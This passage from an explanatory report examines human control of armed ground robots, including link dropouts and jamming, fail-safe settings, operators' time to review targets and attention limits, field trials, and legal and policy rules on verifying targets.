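Links have improved much since then. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink made operations such as the one near Dobropillya possible, partly because it can switch rapidly between frequencies. But he called it "not impervious" to jamming.

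Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calling communication "the most important and most difficult issue" for ground robots. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* gives an example from Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, who once helped another unit guide a robot carrying a wounded soldier over 1.7 km. The unit relied solely on Starlink, and the connection dropped every five metres, so the trip took two and a half hours. At that rate, the connection would have dropped about 340 times, or once every 26 seconds on average. Eugene guessed that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

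Eugene blamed trees and jamming. He said Starlink terminals need GPS to locate themselves, so heavy jamming can cut the link completely. In January 2026, however, the soldier who spoke to TASS claimed that robots under satellite control are immune to electronic warfare as long as the sky is clear and it isn't raining. TASS is a Russian state agency, and the soldier gave no figures. Eugene's account is also one man's recollection, but he had less reason to make it up, since it reflects badly on his own side's equipment.

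Even when the link holds, the video can be poor. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that terminals often provide as little as 10 megabits a second, which degrades the video. According to Pultarova, limited bandwidth limits the robots to about 10 km/h. Congestion may contribute. In US Navy tests of sea and air drones in April 2025, Starlink showed limits "under the load of multiple vehicles", according to an internal report cited in heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path*, via Reuters.

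Having several links makes an outage less likely. Eugene's unit has a robot with 16 connection points that automatically switches to the best one. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) measured the benefit of a second link, using Starlink and OneWeb terminals driven around Copenhagen. In the city centre, the probability of an outage was roughly 12% to 21% on a single network and 2% with both. That is close to what we would expect if the two networks failed independently (12% × 21% = 2.5%), so the second network provided nearly all the benefit one could hope for. A jammer that covers both networks' frequencies would make them fail together, and the second terminal would then add much less.

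A supplier can also interrupt the link. SpaceX, which carries commands to ground robots, also runs Starshield, a military service whose terminals began losing their signal in October 2026 when they moved faster than 160 km/h. No ground robot moves that fast, but Ukrainian units lost drones worth millions of dollars before the limit was lifted a week later, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026). When President Zelensky complained of a similar limit in November, SpaceX told Altman that nothing had changed (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026). A few days later it blamed technical problems for the slowdowns in both months, according to Kommersant's *SpaceX объяснила замедление Starshield техническими проблемами* (2026).

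After Starlink blocked Russian troops' terminals in February 2026, they had to control ground robots from handheld consoles with infantry nearby, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*, which relies on a Ukrainian military outlet. Operators that close to the fighting are no longer safe enough to wait before shooting.

The 31,398 missions that Ukraine counted in October show that links hold well enough for much supply work, but they are weak evidence about control of a gun. This is because a robot carrying water can lose its link for half a minute and still arrive, while a gun that loses its link for one second mid-burst may fire another ten rounds.

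### What the robot does when the link drops

Beskrestnov says that without the control channel a robot either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. This describes the vehicle but not its weapon, which needs a separate setting. The vehicle can stop, drive home or continue along its route. The gun can hold fire, keep tracking a target without firing, or remain authorized to fire.

If the robot holds fire when the link is lost, a person still decides whether to shoot, because the robot cannot fire until an operator is back in contact. Stopping or driving home preserves that control only if the weapon is also made safe. A robot that drives home with an active weapon and a people detector would pass its own soldiers on the way and could fire on them.

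A supply robot that loses its link can continue its route harmlessly, but a robot carrying explosives may carry out an attack by doing so. In the July 2025 surrender in the Kharkiv region, another robot was already approaching the dugout when the Russians held up their sign. If it had lost its link at that moment, and its designers had set it to drive on and explode on arrival, the crew could have watched through the drone above but not stopped it.

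If the gun keeps tracking a target after the link drops but does not fire, a person still decides whether to shoot. However, an operator who regains the picture and finds the gun already aimed at a man may spend less time considering whether the man is still a threat. If the operator approves a target and the link drops before the shot, a gun that keeps the permission may fire 20 seconds later at someone who has since surrendered. The permission would have to expire within a second or two for the approval to mean much, because the facts it was based on may no longer hold. Under veto control, a human check remains only if the gun holds fire as soon as the link drops.

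Testa's team worked to a simple rule, as Lopez reports it. When the link is lost, the system stops what it is doing and doesn't start anything new. To apply it to a burst already under way, the gun has to receive a steady stream of messages confirming that the operator is still holding the trigger, and stop when they cease. The designer then has to choose how long a silence to tolerate:

- With a limit of 100 ms, Starlink's regular changes of satellite could interrupt the gun several times a minute.
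- A limit of 300 ms would ride over most of those changes and cost about four extra rounds at 850 rounds a minute.
- With a limit of two seconds the gun would rarely stop by mistake, but it could fire 28 rounds with nobody in control.

The shortest limit isn't always the best one. Testa pointed out that a soldier firing to save himself and his comrades needs a weapon that doesn't keep stopping because of dropped messages. Better forecasts could ease this conflict a little. Casparsen and colleagues found that the first part of each 15-second period allows a fairly good prediction of the rest, and suggested that a remotely operated vehicle could slow down or halt when the forecast is bad. A gun could hold fire on the same signal, though they did not test this.

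Readers cannot infer any of these settings from a maker's promise that a human approves every shot. DevDroid says its guns have no automatic shooting option, which implies that the Droid won't engage a new target after losing contact. The company would still have to state, in milliseconds, how soon a burst already under way would end.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A robot that stops whenever it loses contact is an easy target for drones, so designers first want it to drive itself to safety. The pressure to let it fire without an operator is stronger. If a robot guarding a trench holds fire whenever its link fails, the enemy can disarm it by jamming the link just before an assault, leaving the soldiers behind it without its covering fire during the attack.

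Some developers would solve this by removing the need for contact. Pultarova reports that Ukrainian innovators hope autonomous machines will take over most activities along the front and, because they need no real-time human oversight, will be immune to jamming. They probably would be, but without a radio link an operator could not call them off, even after seeing a white flag through a drone's camera.

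Jamming is a much better argument for autonomous driving than for autonomous fire. A robot that loses contact can drive itself back to a place with a signal while its gun stays locked, which saves the machine and leaves the shooting to people. The argument for autonomous fire is also weaker for robots that guard a fixed position, because the crew can control the gun through a buried cable, with a radio as backup, and test both before the enemy arrives. It is stronger for raids deep in enemy territory, where a cable won't reach and no infantry can take over.

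Even autonomous driving is far from solved. RAND notes that the robots' autonomy has mostly covered specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. It adds that the computing power for navigating a battlefield either makes the robot more expensive or has to sit elsewhere, in which case the robot depends on a link again. Tollast expects the Ukrainians to "probably crack the problem at scale", but Noone writes that, for now, even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the lines. Beskrestnov lists autonomous modes, but also signal relays and mixed communication channels, which would keep the operator in contact with the gun.

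## Time to review a target, and attention across several robots

Even over a perfect link, an operator can refuse a bad shot only if they have time to look at the target before the gun fires. That time depends on how long the target stays in view and how many other robots the operator is watching.

### A walking man and a running man

Suppose a robot guards a trench, and its crew wants to stop any attacker before he comes within 300 metres. If a man appears at 600 metres and walks towards the trench at 2 metres a second, the operator has 150 seconds to decide. If a man instead runs across a 10-metre gap between two buildings at 4 metres a second, he is in view for 2.5 seconds.

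The table lists what a review might contain. Public measurements of the separate steps are hard to find, so the times are assumptions.

| Step | Full review (s) | Short check (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the cue and find it on the screen | 2 | 2 |
| Zoom in and steady the picture | 3 | 3 |
| Look for a weapon, a uniform or a sign of surrender | 8 | 8 |
| Check the surroundings with the wide camera | 5 | – |
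| Check the map for friendly troops | 5 | – |
| Ask a drone crew or the command post, and wait for the answer | 20 | – |
| Decide and give the command | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 15 |

The 150 seconds would be enough for three full reviews, but the operator can't use all of that time. With the 6-degree thermal camera from the earlier example, the operator can recognise the walking man as a person at about 570 metres, 15 seconds after he appears. The operator can't tell what kind of person he is until about 360 metres, when only 30 seconds remain. That is too little time for the full review, unless the operator has already called the drone crew. The operator can't reliably tell a rifle from a shovel until about 210 metres. Waiting to make that distinction means letting the man walk 90 metres past the line, which takes another 45 seconds. A better camera or a drone overhead would help this operator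 much more than quicker reactions.

The running man is gone before the operator can finish even the short check. At 300 metres, latency and the bullet's flight take about half a second of the 2.5. In the two seconds left, the operator can notice him and press a button, but can't work out who he is. The shot could still be based on a proper judgement if a drone crew had followed the man to the building and identified him there. Otherwise the operator is only carrying out an earlier decision, such as an order to treat anyone who crosses the gap as an attacker, and would also fire on a villager running from the same building.

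### When the review doesn't finish in time

If the operator doesn't answer in time, an approval system holds fire and a veto system shoots. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts and the operator finishes checking 70 of them in time. If five out of six alerts are false, as in the first base-rate example, the remaining 30 involve about 5 attackers and 25 false alerts. An approval system doesn't fire in any of these 30 cases, so the 5 attackers get through, while a veto system fires in all 30, including the 25 false alerts.

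The case for a veto system is strongest during an assault. If 91% of alerts are correct, an approval system lets about 27 attackers through, while a veto system fires at those 27 and wrongly at about 3 others. The 27 attackers may kill the soldiers in the trench. But this advantage lasts only as long as the assault, and somebody has to switch the robot back to approval afterwards.

Approval also fails safely only if the operator is willing to let the time run out. An operator who fears for the soldiers in the trench may approve based only on the box, and automation bias makes that more likely. The gun then fires at the same people as it would under veto, and the log records a human command for every burst.

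Under veto, the designer decides how long a review may take. The ten-second countdown in the bridge example is shorter than the short check in the table. A longer countdown would allow more time for review but would also give a real attacker more time, and the designer has to balance the two before knowing who will be on the bridge.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was about AI targeting in general. For ground robots, the warning applies very well to the running man but much less to the walking man, because the operator of a robot watching open ground may have minutes to review him.

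Armies are nonetheless trying to shorten the targeting process. During Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya, the British Army used two tracked robots as forward scouts and connected them directly to its digital targeting network for the first time. The network also linked them with the HX-2, a drone that explodes on its target. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) reports a tenfold gain in speed.

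A gain of that size could be good or bad for human judgement. If messages that used to wait in an inbox now arrive at once, the person who decides may have more time to review the target. But if a cycle that used to take ten minutes now takes one, a 45-second review leaves 15 seconds for everything else, and shortening the review is an obvious way for a commander to keep the tenfold gain. Telling which of these happened would require review times from before and after the change, measured separately from the rest of the cycle.

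### How many robots one operator can manage

In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can run:

fan-out = (time a robot runs unattended ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

Suppose each robot runs for 90 seconds without help and then needs a 45-second review. While one robot runs unattended, the operator can serve two others, so the fan-out is 90/45 + 1 = 3.

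How many robots one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. DARPA's RACER programme develops software for driving off-road, and its goals for one phase included an average speed of about 29 km/h with roughly one operator intervention every 10 km, according to Army Recognition's *US Army to test new RACER robot breacher*. At that speed, 10 km takes about 21 minutes. If each intervention takes a minute, one person could in theory handle the interventions for more than 20 robots. These are goals rather than results. Even if the vehicles met them, the same person could review targets for only three robots in the example above.

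Driving also demands more attention at some times than at others. During a training exercise, combat engineer James Chubb operated a RACER vehicle and another that can lay smoke. According to the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*, he usually only had to enter a destination, but could take over with a controller when the ground got too narrow or difficult. Somebody running both vehicles at once couldn't pay much attention to one while steering the other by hand. That would hardly matter if the unattended vehicle were waiting to lay smoke, but it would matter if that vehicle were armed and had just detected a person.

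The formula assumes that the robots take turns, but they may need the operator at the same moment. Suppose there are four robots and each needs the operator a third of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none of them needs the operator is (2/3)⁴, or 16/81. The chance that exactly one does is 4 × (1/3) × (2/3)³, or 32/81. Two or more therefore need the operator at once 33/81 of the time, or about 41%.

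| Robots | Two or more need attention at once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 6 | 65% |

The formula gives a maximum of three robots here, because four would together need a third more attention than one person has. Even with three, some robot is waiting for the operator about a quarter of the time. The real figure would be higher, since a robot that has waited still needs attention afterwards and may then delay the next one.

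In a 2008 study of drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the calculation of how many aircraft one person can control. They counted the time an aircraft spends in the queue, the time the operator needs to understand its situation again, and the time lost when the operator doesn't notice that it needs help. In their simulation, these delays reduced the number one person could control by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the main cause.

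Independence is also a generous assumption for armed robots, because four robots guarding the same trench will probably all raise alerts when an attack comes. The operator reaches the last robot after 45 seconds with the short check, or after two and a quarter minutes with the full review. Under approval, the last robot cannot fire during that wait. Under veto with a 20-second countdown, the operator has time for only one short check before the other three robots fire. A button that stops all four would prevent this and would be easy to provide, but pressing it would disarm the whole position during an attack.

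### Trials with soldiers from 2018 to 2024

In the US Army's early experience, several people operated one robot. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) report in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* that in October 2018 a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines spent a week at Fort Benning, Georgia, with the Robotic Wingman, a driverless Humvee with a remote weapon station. Each crew had five people in a second Humvee: an engineer who drove it, a commander, an operator of a long-range sensor, a driver for the robot and a gunner for its weapon. The commander authorised each engagement, and the gunner pulled the trigger.

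Evaluators showed targets for 50 seconds, in which the crew had to detect, identify, decide, engage and assess. The full review in the table above would take 45 seconds, leaving 5 for aiming and firing. Real fights may be shorter. One crew comment was that "most firefights are over in 10s", which wouldn't leave time for even the short check.

In runs without ammunition, each with seven engagements, the two crews together passed 7 of 14 on the first day and 13 of 14 on the last, so practice probably helped a great deal. With live ammunition, they passed 11 of the 22 engagements that received a score. The two results aren't directly comparable, because without ammunition the crews didn't have to hit anything, and completing an engagement depended on the commander's observation. The scores also combine performance, timing and communication, so they don't show how long the crews took to identify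 a target.

The crews' comments are more useful on that point. To label a target as friendly or hostile, the commander had to go through several menus and press many buttons. The crews said this took a great deal of time and asked for the sensor operator to be able to do it. The list of threats also changed order during an engagement, so a commander who looked away to check the video could easily select the wrong entry on returning to the list.

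Nobody reported information overload, and the robot's driver often had too little to do. This suggests that one person could drive several such robots, or drive one and help with something else, but not that one person could do the commander's and gunner's work for several. The crews also wanted more automation for that work. In the simulator, software could turn the gun towards a target that the sensor operator had marked, and both crews wanted this on the real vehicle, where the engineers had left it off because of a technical problem.

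Faults took up much of the crews' attention. Video froze, the link dropped, and the gun repeatedly misfired. In one live run, the gun jumped upwards on the gunner's screen three times in the middle of a trigger pull, and it also fired at too high an angle, which led to a ceasefire. In another, a screen froze and, in the same engagement, the gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Wingman was a prototype with two inexperienced crews, so these faults don't show how often current robots fail. But they show that operators need time to work out whether the machine has carried out a command, and neither the table nor the fan-out formula includes that time.

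Later trials used more robots. The U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* describes one, held before late 2021, in which soldiers in control vehicles operated robots armed with 7.62 mm machine guns from up to 2,000 metres away. Dense forest shortened that range. Ross Coffman, the general in charge of the Army's new combat vehicles, said the aim was to give commanders "more decision space".

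In July 2024 a cavalry platoon tried to run four robots from two control vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions, but it needed a third vehicle to work effectively (Lacdan, 2024, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*). In September the troop used three control vehicles. The operators' limited attention was probably not the only reason for the third vehicle, since Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, who heads the Army's armour school, also mentioned the need to operate across different radio networks. Colonel Scott Shaw said the Army still had two soldiers to each robot in some cases and was working towards one soldier controlling many.

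### The Fort Knox trial of October 2026

DARPA's trial at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026 came closer to Shaw's aim. An operator received a tip about a simulated threat, with satellite images, and sent four driverless vehicles to search the area. The operator needed only a few marks on a map to set a route, because the vehicles used their own sensors to assess the terrain. One vehicle drove ahead while three waited. Halfway up a hill, the lead vehicle detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders. Two others came forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. The last vehicle then moved up to assess the result, according to Tom's Hardware, which draws on DARPA's post about the trial.

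Three of the four vehicles carried a drone. OKDIARIO notes that the Army's photo captions identify these as single-use attack drones from Anduril, on vehicles from Overland AI. Campbell and Slayton report that the operator could look at what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone at it.

Software both found and tracked the targets. The trial was the first test of the whole chain from satellite image to vehicles on the ground, and the chain seems to have worked. About two dozen military and government visitors watched.

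The trial is weak evidence, though, of how many robots one person can supervise. According to a photo caption in Campbell and Slayton's report, one operator supervised the four vehicles, but OKDIARIO describes more than one operator following the vehicles' movements and communications from a room. If several people shared the work, the trial did not show one person supervising four robots. The accounts also describe only one simulated strike, so the operator may never have had to choose between two robots that needed a decision at the same time.

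The lead vehicle's stop is an example of the waiting that the fan-out formula leaves out. On a range in Kentucky, the vehicle could wait for orders as long as necessary, but at the front it would be stopped on an open slope in view of whatever it had just found. Every second of the operator's review would add to its risk, which gives the operator a reason to hurry even though no person is in danger.

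OKDIARIO points out that no data on hits, misses or response times are public. Without them, nobody outside the project can tell how long the operator looked at the cropped image or how many detections were false. Response times would have been easy to record, since the software can log when it sends each image and when the answer comes back.

DARPA planned another trial for December to collect soldiers' opinions, and no results had appeared by early that month. Gregory, DARPA's technical adviser, called soldiers the best evaluators because they give honest opinions. The Wingman crews' complaint about the menus suggests that he is right to ask them. But soldiers can't judge from their impressions how many wrong targets they approved, so the trial would also have to include false alerts and count how many the soldiers approve.

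DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) described RACER in January as approaching its conclusion. RACER began as a driving programme, so its long record of testing is mainly evidence about navigation. In the same series of experiments that Army Recognition describes, the smaller vehicles drove more than 150 miles autonomously, by day and by night. A vehicle that needs less help with driving gives its operator more time to look at targets. The army that buys it decides whether the operator uses that time for targets or supervises four more vehicles instead.

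### The 45-day defence and the problem of long watches

The Droid TW 12.7 that helped hold a Ukrainian position for 45 days posed the opposite problem, because its operator probably had very little to do most of that time. The robot drove out each morning and came back for ammunition and charging, so it did not watch the position for the full 1,080 hours. Even at top speed, each trip would have taken between half an hour and an hour and a half, depending on which account of the distance is right. Something else had to watch the position during those trips.

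Psychologists have studied such watches since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of the decline came early, so a soldier's attention could already have dropped before the end of the first hour.

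People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments found that many such misses were hasty key presses, which people corrected if they had the chance. A robot's display could give operators that chance by keeping a dismissed alert on the screen for a few seconds. Operators can't correct a hasty approval this way, because the gun has already fired.

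The decline Mackworth measured may well differ in size for robot crews, because watching a live battlefield is less dull than watching a pointer on a dial, and a soldier whose friends depend on him has more reason to stay awake than a laboratory volunteer. But motivation doesn't remove the problem, and unlike Mackworth's volunteers, the soldier may also be cold, hungry and short of sleep.

Short shifts are the obvious remedy. If the Droid's watch lasted 12 hours a day, a single operator would spend all but the first half hour in the period when Mackworth's observers missed the most. Three operators who changed places every half hour would each watch for four hours a day, with an hour's rest between turns. This would require three trained people for one gun, and each new operator would need some time to learn what had been happening. We can't judge how alert the Droid's operators were from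 the figure of 45 days, because it doesn't include how many there were or how long each of them watched.

The drones overhead took much of this load off the operator, who fired on a signal from others. An operator who waits for a call doesn't have to detect a small movement after five hours of nothing. But the drone crews and the people at the command post have to stay alert instead, and they may be watching several feeds at once. When the call comes, the operator also has to go from resting to making a decision about a particular man within seconds. If the caller has watched the man for a minute, the operator can rely on that observation, provided the call includes what the caller saw and not only where to shoot.

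## What law and military policy require of the human

International humanitarian law (IHL) binds a soldier who fires a robot's gun from a tablet just as it binds one who fires a rifle from a trench. Three of its rules matter most before the soldier fires. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objectives, but not civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers also may not attack an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires practical steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target and stopping an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

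These rules concern what the attacker has found out about the target, and none of them requires a person to press a button. An army can therefore keep its promise that a human approves every shot and still break the law.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the treaty, while the United States and Turkey are not. But Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a University of Exeter working paper, that the duty is also part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

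It is unclear whether a tablet operator "decides upon" an attack and so has a duty to verify the target. When diplomats negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria thought this duty could realistically apply only to senior commanders. The British military manual extends it to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. In the 45-day defence, the Droid's operator opened fire on a signal from others. By the British test, an operator who may wait or refuse shares the duty to verify. If the operator has to fire on every signal, the duty lies mainly with whoever gives the signal. But under another part of Article 57, soldiers must stop an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, so even that operator has to stop firing on seeing raised hands.

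"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The military considerations include danger to friendly forces and competing demands for reconnaissance. The operator's safety is therefore legally important. A soldier in a trench may have to shoot at once to stay alive, but an operator under cover who is watching a man cross open ground can usually ask a drone crew for another view. If that takes 20 seconds and endangers nobody, it is hard to argue that it wasn't feasible. But if the robot is protecting soldiers from an assault, some of them may die during those 20 seconds, and that risk also affects what is feasible.

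States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation. In the first base-rate example, only 16% of the detector's alerts were for a hostile person, so a shot based on the alert alone would fail even Norway's test. During an assault, when 91% of alerts were correct, such a shot might pass. The US manual also says that being a male of military age is not enough to make someone a target, and a people detector does not establish even that much.

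The duty also applies to the particular person or object under attack. Sari cites the appeal judgment against Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, in which the judges refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. An order to shoot anyone who crosses a certain gap between buildings also relies on the zone. Crossing the gap may be good evidence that a person is an enemy, but it doesn't prove it, because a villager might run across too.

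Verification also has to stay current until the attack. Denmark's and Norway's manuals state that putting someone on an approved target list does not complete verification, and Norway's requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. A crew that stores target positions in a turret such as the Buria must therefore still check who is there before firing.

### Sari's four parts, applied to a robot

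Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the law allows an attack on that kind of target, and confirms that the person or object about to be hit is the one checked earlier. He calls the last part "individuation". He works out who does each part in two configurations modelled on real Israeli weapons.

The Harpy is a drone that attacks radars. It flies to an area chosen in advance, detects radar signals and compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems. When it finds a match, it dives onto the radar without further human approval, but aborts if the radar stops transmitting before impact. People have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets and set how close a match must be. The weapon's remaining task is fairly simple because the signal it detects is what defines the target category.

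The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and software that recognises types of target. The crew normally assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a broader use, in which a similar weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns in unknown positions. The weapon has to classify the objects it detects, rank the candidates and track one until impact. It identifies targets by learned visual features, such as the outline of a vehicle, so its reliability depends on how well those features match what makes the target lawful. Sari adds that if the software can also adjust the target profile itself, it starts to change the legal category that people set.

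The table applies his four parts to a ground robot that fires at people.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on SPICE-250 | Robot under approval | Robot under veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Weapon detects radar signals, using a library that people prepared | Weapon's camera searches the area for types that people chose | Robot's cameras, drones and other people | Robot's cameras, and other sources if the operator has time |
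| Assess reliability | Weapon applies a preset level of confidence | Weapon applies a preset level of confidence | Operator judges the picture and the software's label | Software applies a preset level, unless the operator objects |
| Decide whether an attack is lawful | People decide for the category before launch | People decide for the categories before launch | Operator decides about this person | People set a rule in advance, and the operator may correct it |
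| Single out the target | Weapon | Weapon | Operator selects a figure, and software tracks it | Software |

The veto column shows why people are much harder targets for such a weapon than radars. Shutting down a radar stops the signal that the Harpy follows, but a people detector goes on marking a man after he raises his hands in surrender, even though the law then protects him from attack. "Person" is also not a category of lawful target, so the crew can't settle the legal question in advance by choosing it. Adding "with a rifle" to the profile would help only partly, since a wounded soldier may still be lying on his rifle.

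Requiring the operator's approval gives the legal decision to the right person, but only if the operator has the information to make it. In the hypothetical surrender case, the operator saw a man with a rifle but not the cardboard sign beside him. The first part of verification had failed, so his legal conclusion was wrong even if he reasoned correctly from the picture. If he could have zoomed out, he had also not done everything feasible.

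The last part can fail even after a careful approval. Suppose the operator approves fire at one of two men, both walk behind a wall, and the tracking software locks on to the other when they come out. The gun then fires at a man nobody has checked. To prevent this, the approval should lapse whenever the software loses the target, so that the operator has to identify the man again as Norway's manual requires.

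### Can people finish verifying before activation?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful under international humanitarian law, though machines may perform technical tasks for them. An autonomous weapon selects its targets after a person activates it, so the ICRC concludes that the person must make the legal assessment at activation. This requires the user to anticipate every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC therefore wants limits on targets, area and duration, because nobody could anticipate all possible strikes without them.

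Sari argues that target verification can't be reserved for people. The target may not have appeared when the operator activates the weapon, so the operator may have nothing to confirm. The operator can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the next vehicle the sensor finds will be a launcher or a lorry. If only people may make that assessment, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

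Sari would drop the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. He argues that Article 57 addresses the people who plan or decide upon attacks but doesn't prescribe which tools they use to fulfil the duty. In his view, a machine could do all four parts if it verified targets reliably enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian cost. But he holds that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal.

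The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2025) agrees with Sari that an assessment made long before the attack is not enough, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It wants a person to exercise control at the time of the attack, because the expected harm to civilians can change quickly with the situation.

Sari's point about timing is convincing, since nobody can verify a target that hasn't arrived yet. The ICRC's limits still make sense because they reduce what is left unverified. If a weapon may attack only tanks, for ten minutes, in a valley that people have just searched, there is much less left to confirm than if it guards a village road for a week.

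The two positions lead to much the same result today for ground robots that shoot at people. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under Sari's test, a machine would have to tell an attacker from a villager or a man who has just surrendered, and the available detectors have not been shown to do that. The disagreement will matter more if such software improves, because that would weaken Sari's objection but not the ICRC's.

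The same timing problem affects proportionality. Nobody can weigh the harm to a child beside the target until there is a target. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send information back so that a person makes the assessment, it can make the assessment itself, or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk. He considers current AI unfit to make the assessment. With an approval robot, the operator is already there to make it, provided the screen shows the child.

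### US and British policy

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level depends on the weapon and how troops use it.

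US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a robot that fires unless its operator vetoes the attack counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and prioritise possible targets. A robot that needs an operator's approval before it fires therefore normally counts as semi-autonomous. The Fort Knox vehicles would too if, as Gregory said, they don't fire until a human tells them to.

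The distinction determines how much scrutiny the weapon gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it stops or asks for more input if it can't. Semi-autonomous weapons can skip this senior review but still need the ordinary legal review. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks can also skip the senior review, but only if they fire at objects such as missiles or drones. A robot that shoots people unless its operator vetoes the shot would need the senior review, unless the deputy defence secretary waived it for an urgent military need.

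For both kinds of weapon, the controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status clearly, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The Wingman commander's slow, shifting menus would be hard to justify under that standard. The 2012 version also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle not pick new targets when it loses contact with its operator.

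The January 2023 version seems to have remained in force well into 2026, since Sari cites it in a paper whose web sources he checked in August. But the policy can change without a vote in Congress, so it is a weaker guarantee than a law or treaty.

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The policy could therefore accept a weapon that nobody supervises during the attack, if people had set its limits properly.

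Britain has also drawn an unusual line between detecting and selecting targets. According to Sari, it argued in 2018 that systems such as Phalanx, a ship's automatic anti-missile gun, detect targets using a controller's settings but do not both detect and select them by their own reasoning. On that view, a robot that fires at anyone matching a preset profile might not count as selecting a target, though it would clearly be autonomous under the US directive.

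### Which rules a definition brings in

A robot whose operator picks each target falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. The claim that "a human decides" therefore helps determine whether special rules for autonomous weapons apply. The ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply either way.

The main international forum for these definitions is a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group has changed its wording repeatedly. In 2019 it referred to autonomy in "identification, selection or engagement". If any one of these functions is enough, a robot whose software identifies people might meet the definition even though a person fires the gun. A later draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a weapon that can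 "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. Because this wording requires all three functions, a robot falls outside the definition if a person selects each target.

States that prefer "and" worry that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully. States that prefer "or" worry about loopholes. In Sari's example, a weapon could be exempt because a person nominally chooses its targets by rubber-stamping the machine's proposals, although an operator who approves 60% of false cues adds very little judgement. A manufacturer could then keep the approval button partly to avoid stricter rules.

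Sari suggests returning to "select and engage", taking "select" to include identifying the target. He would then ask which tasks people do before activation and which the machine does afterwards. This is a better question than whether there is a button, though states would still have to decide how much an operator must check before approval counts as a real choice.

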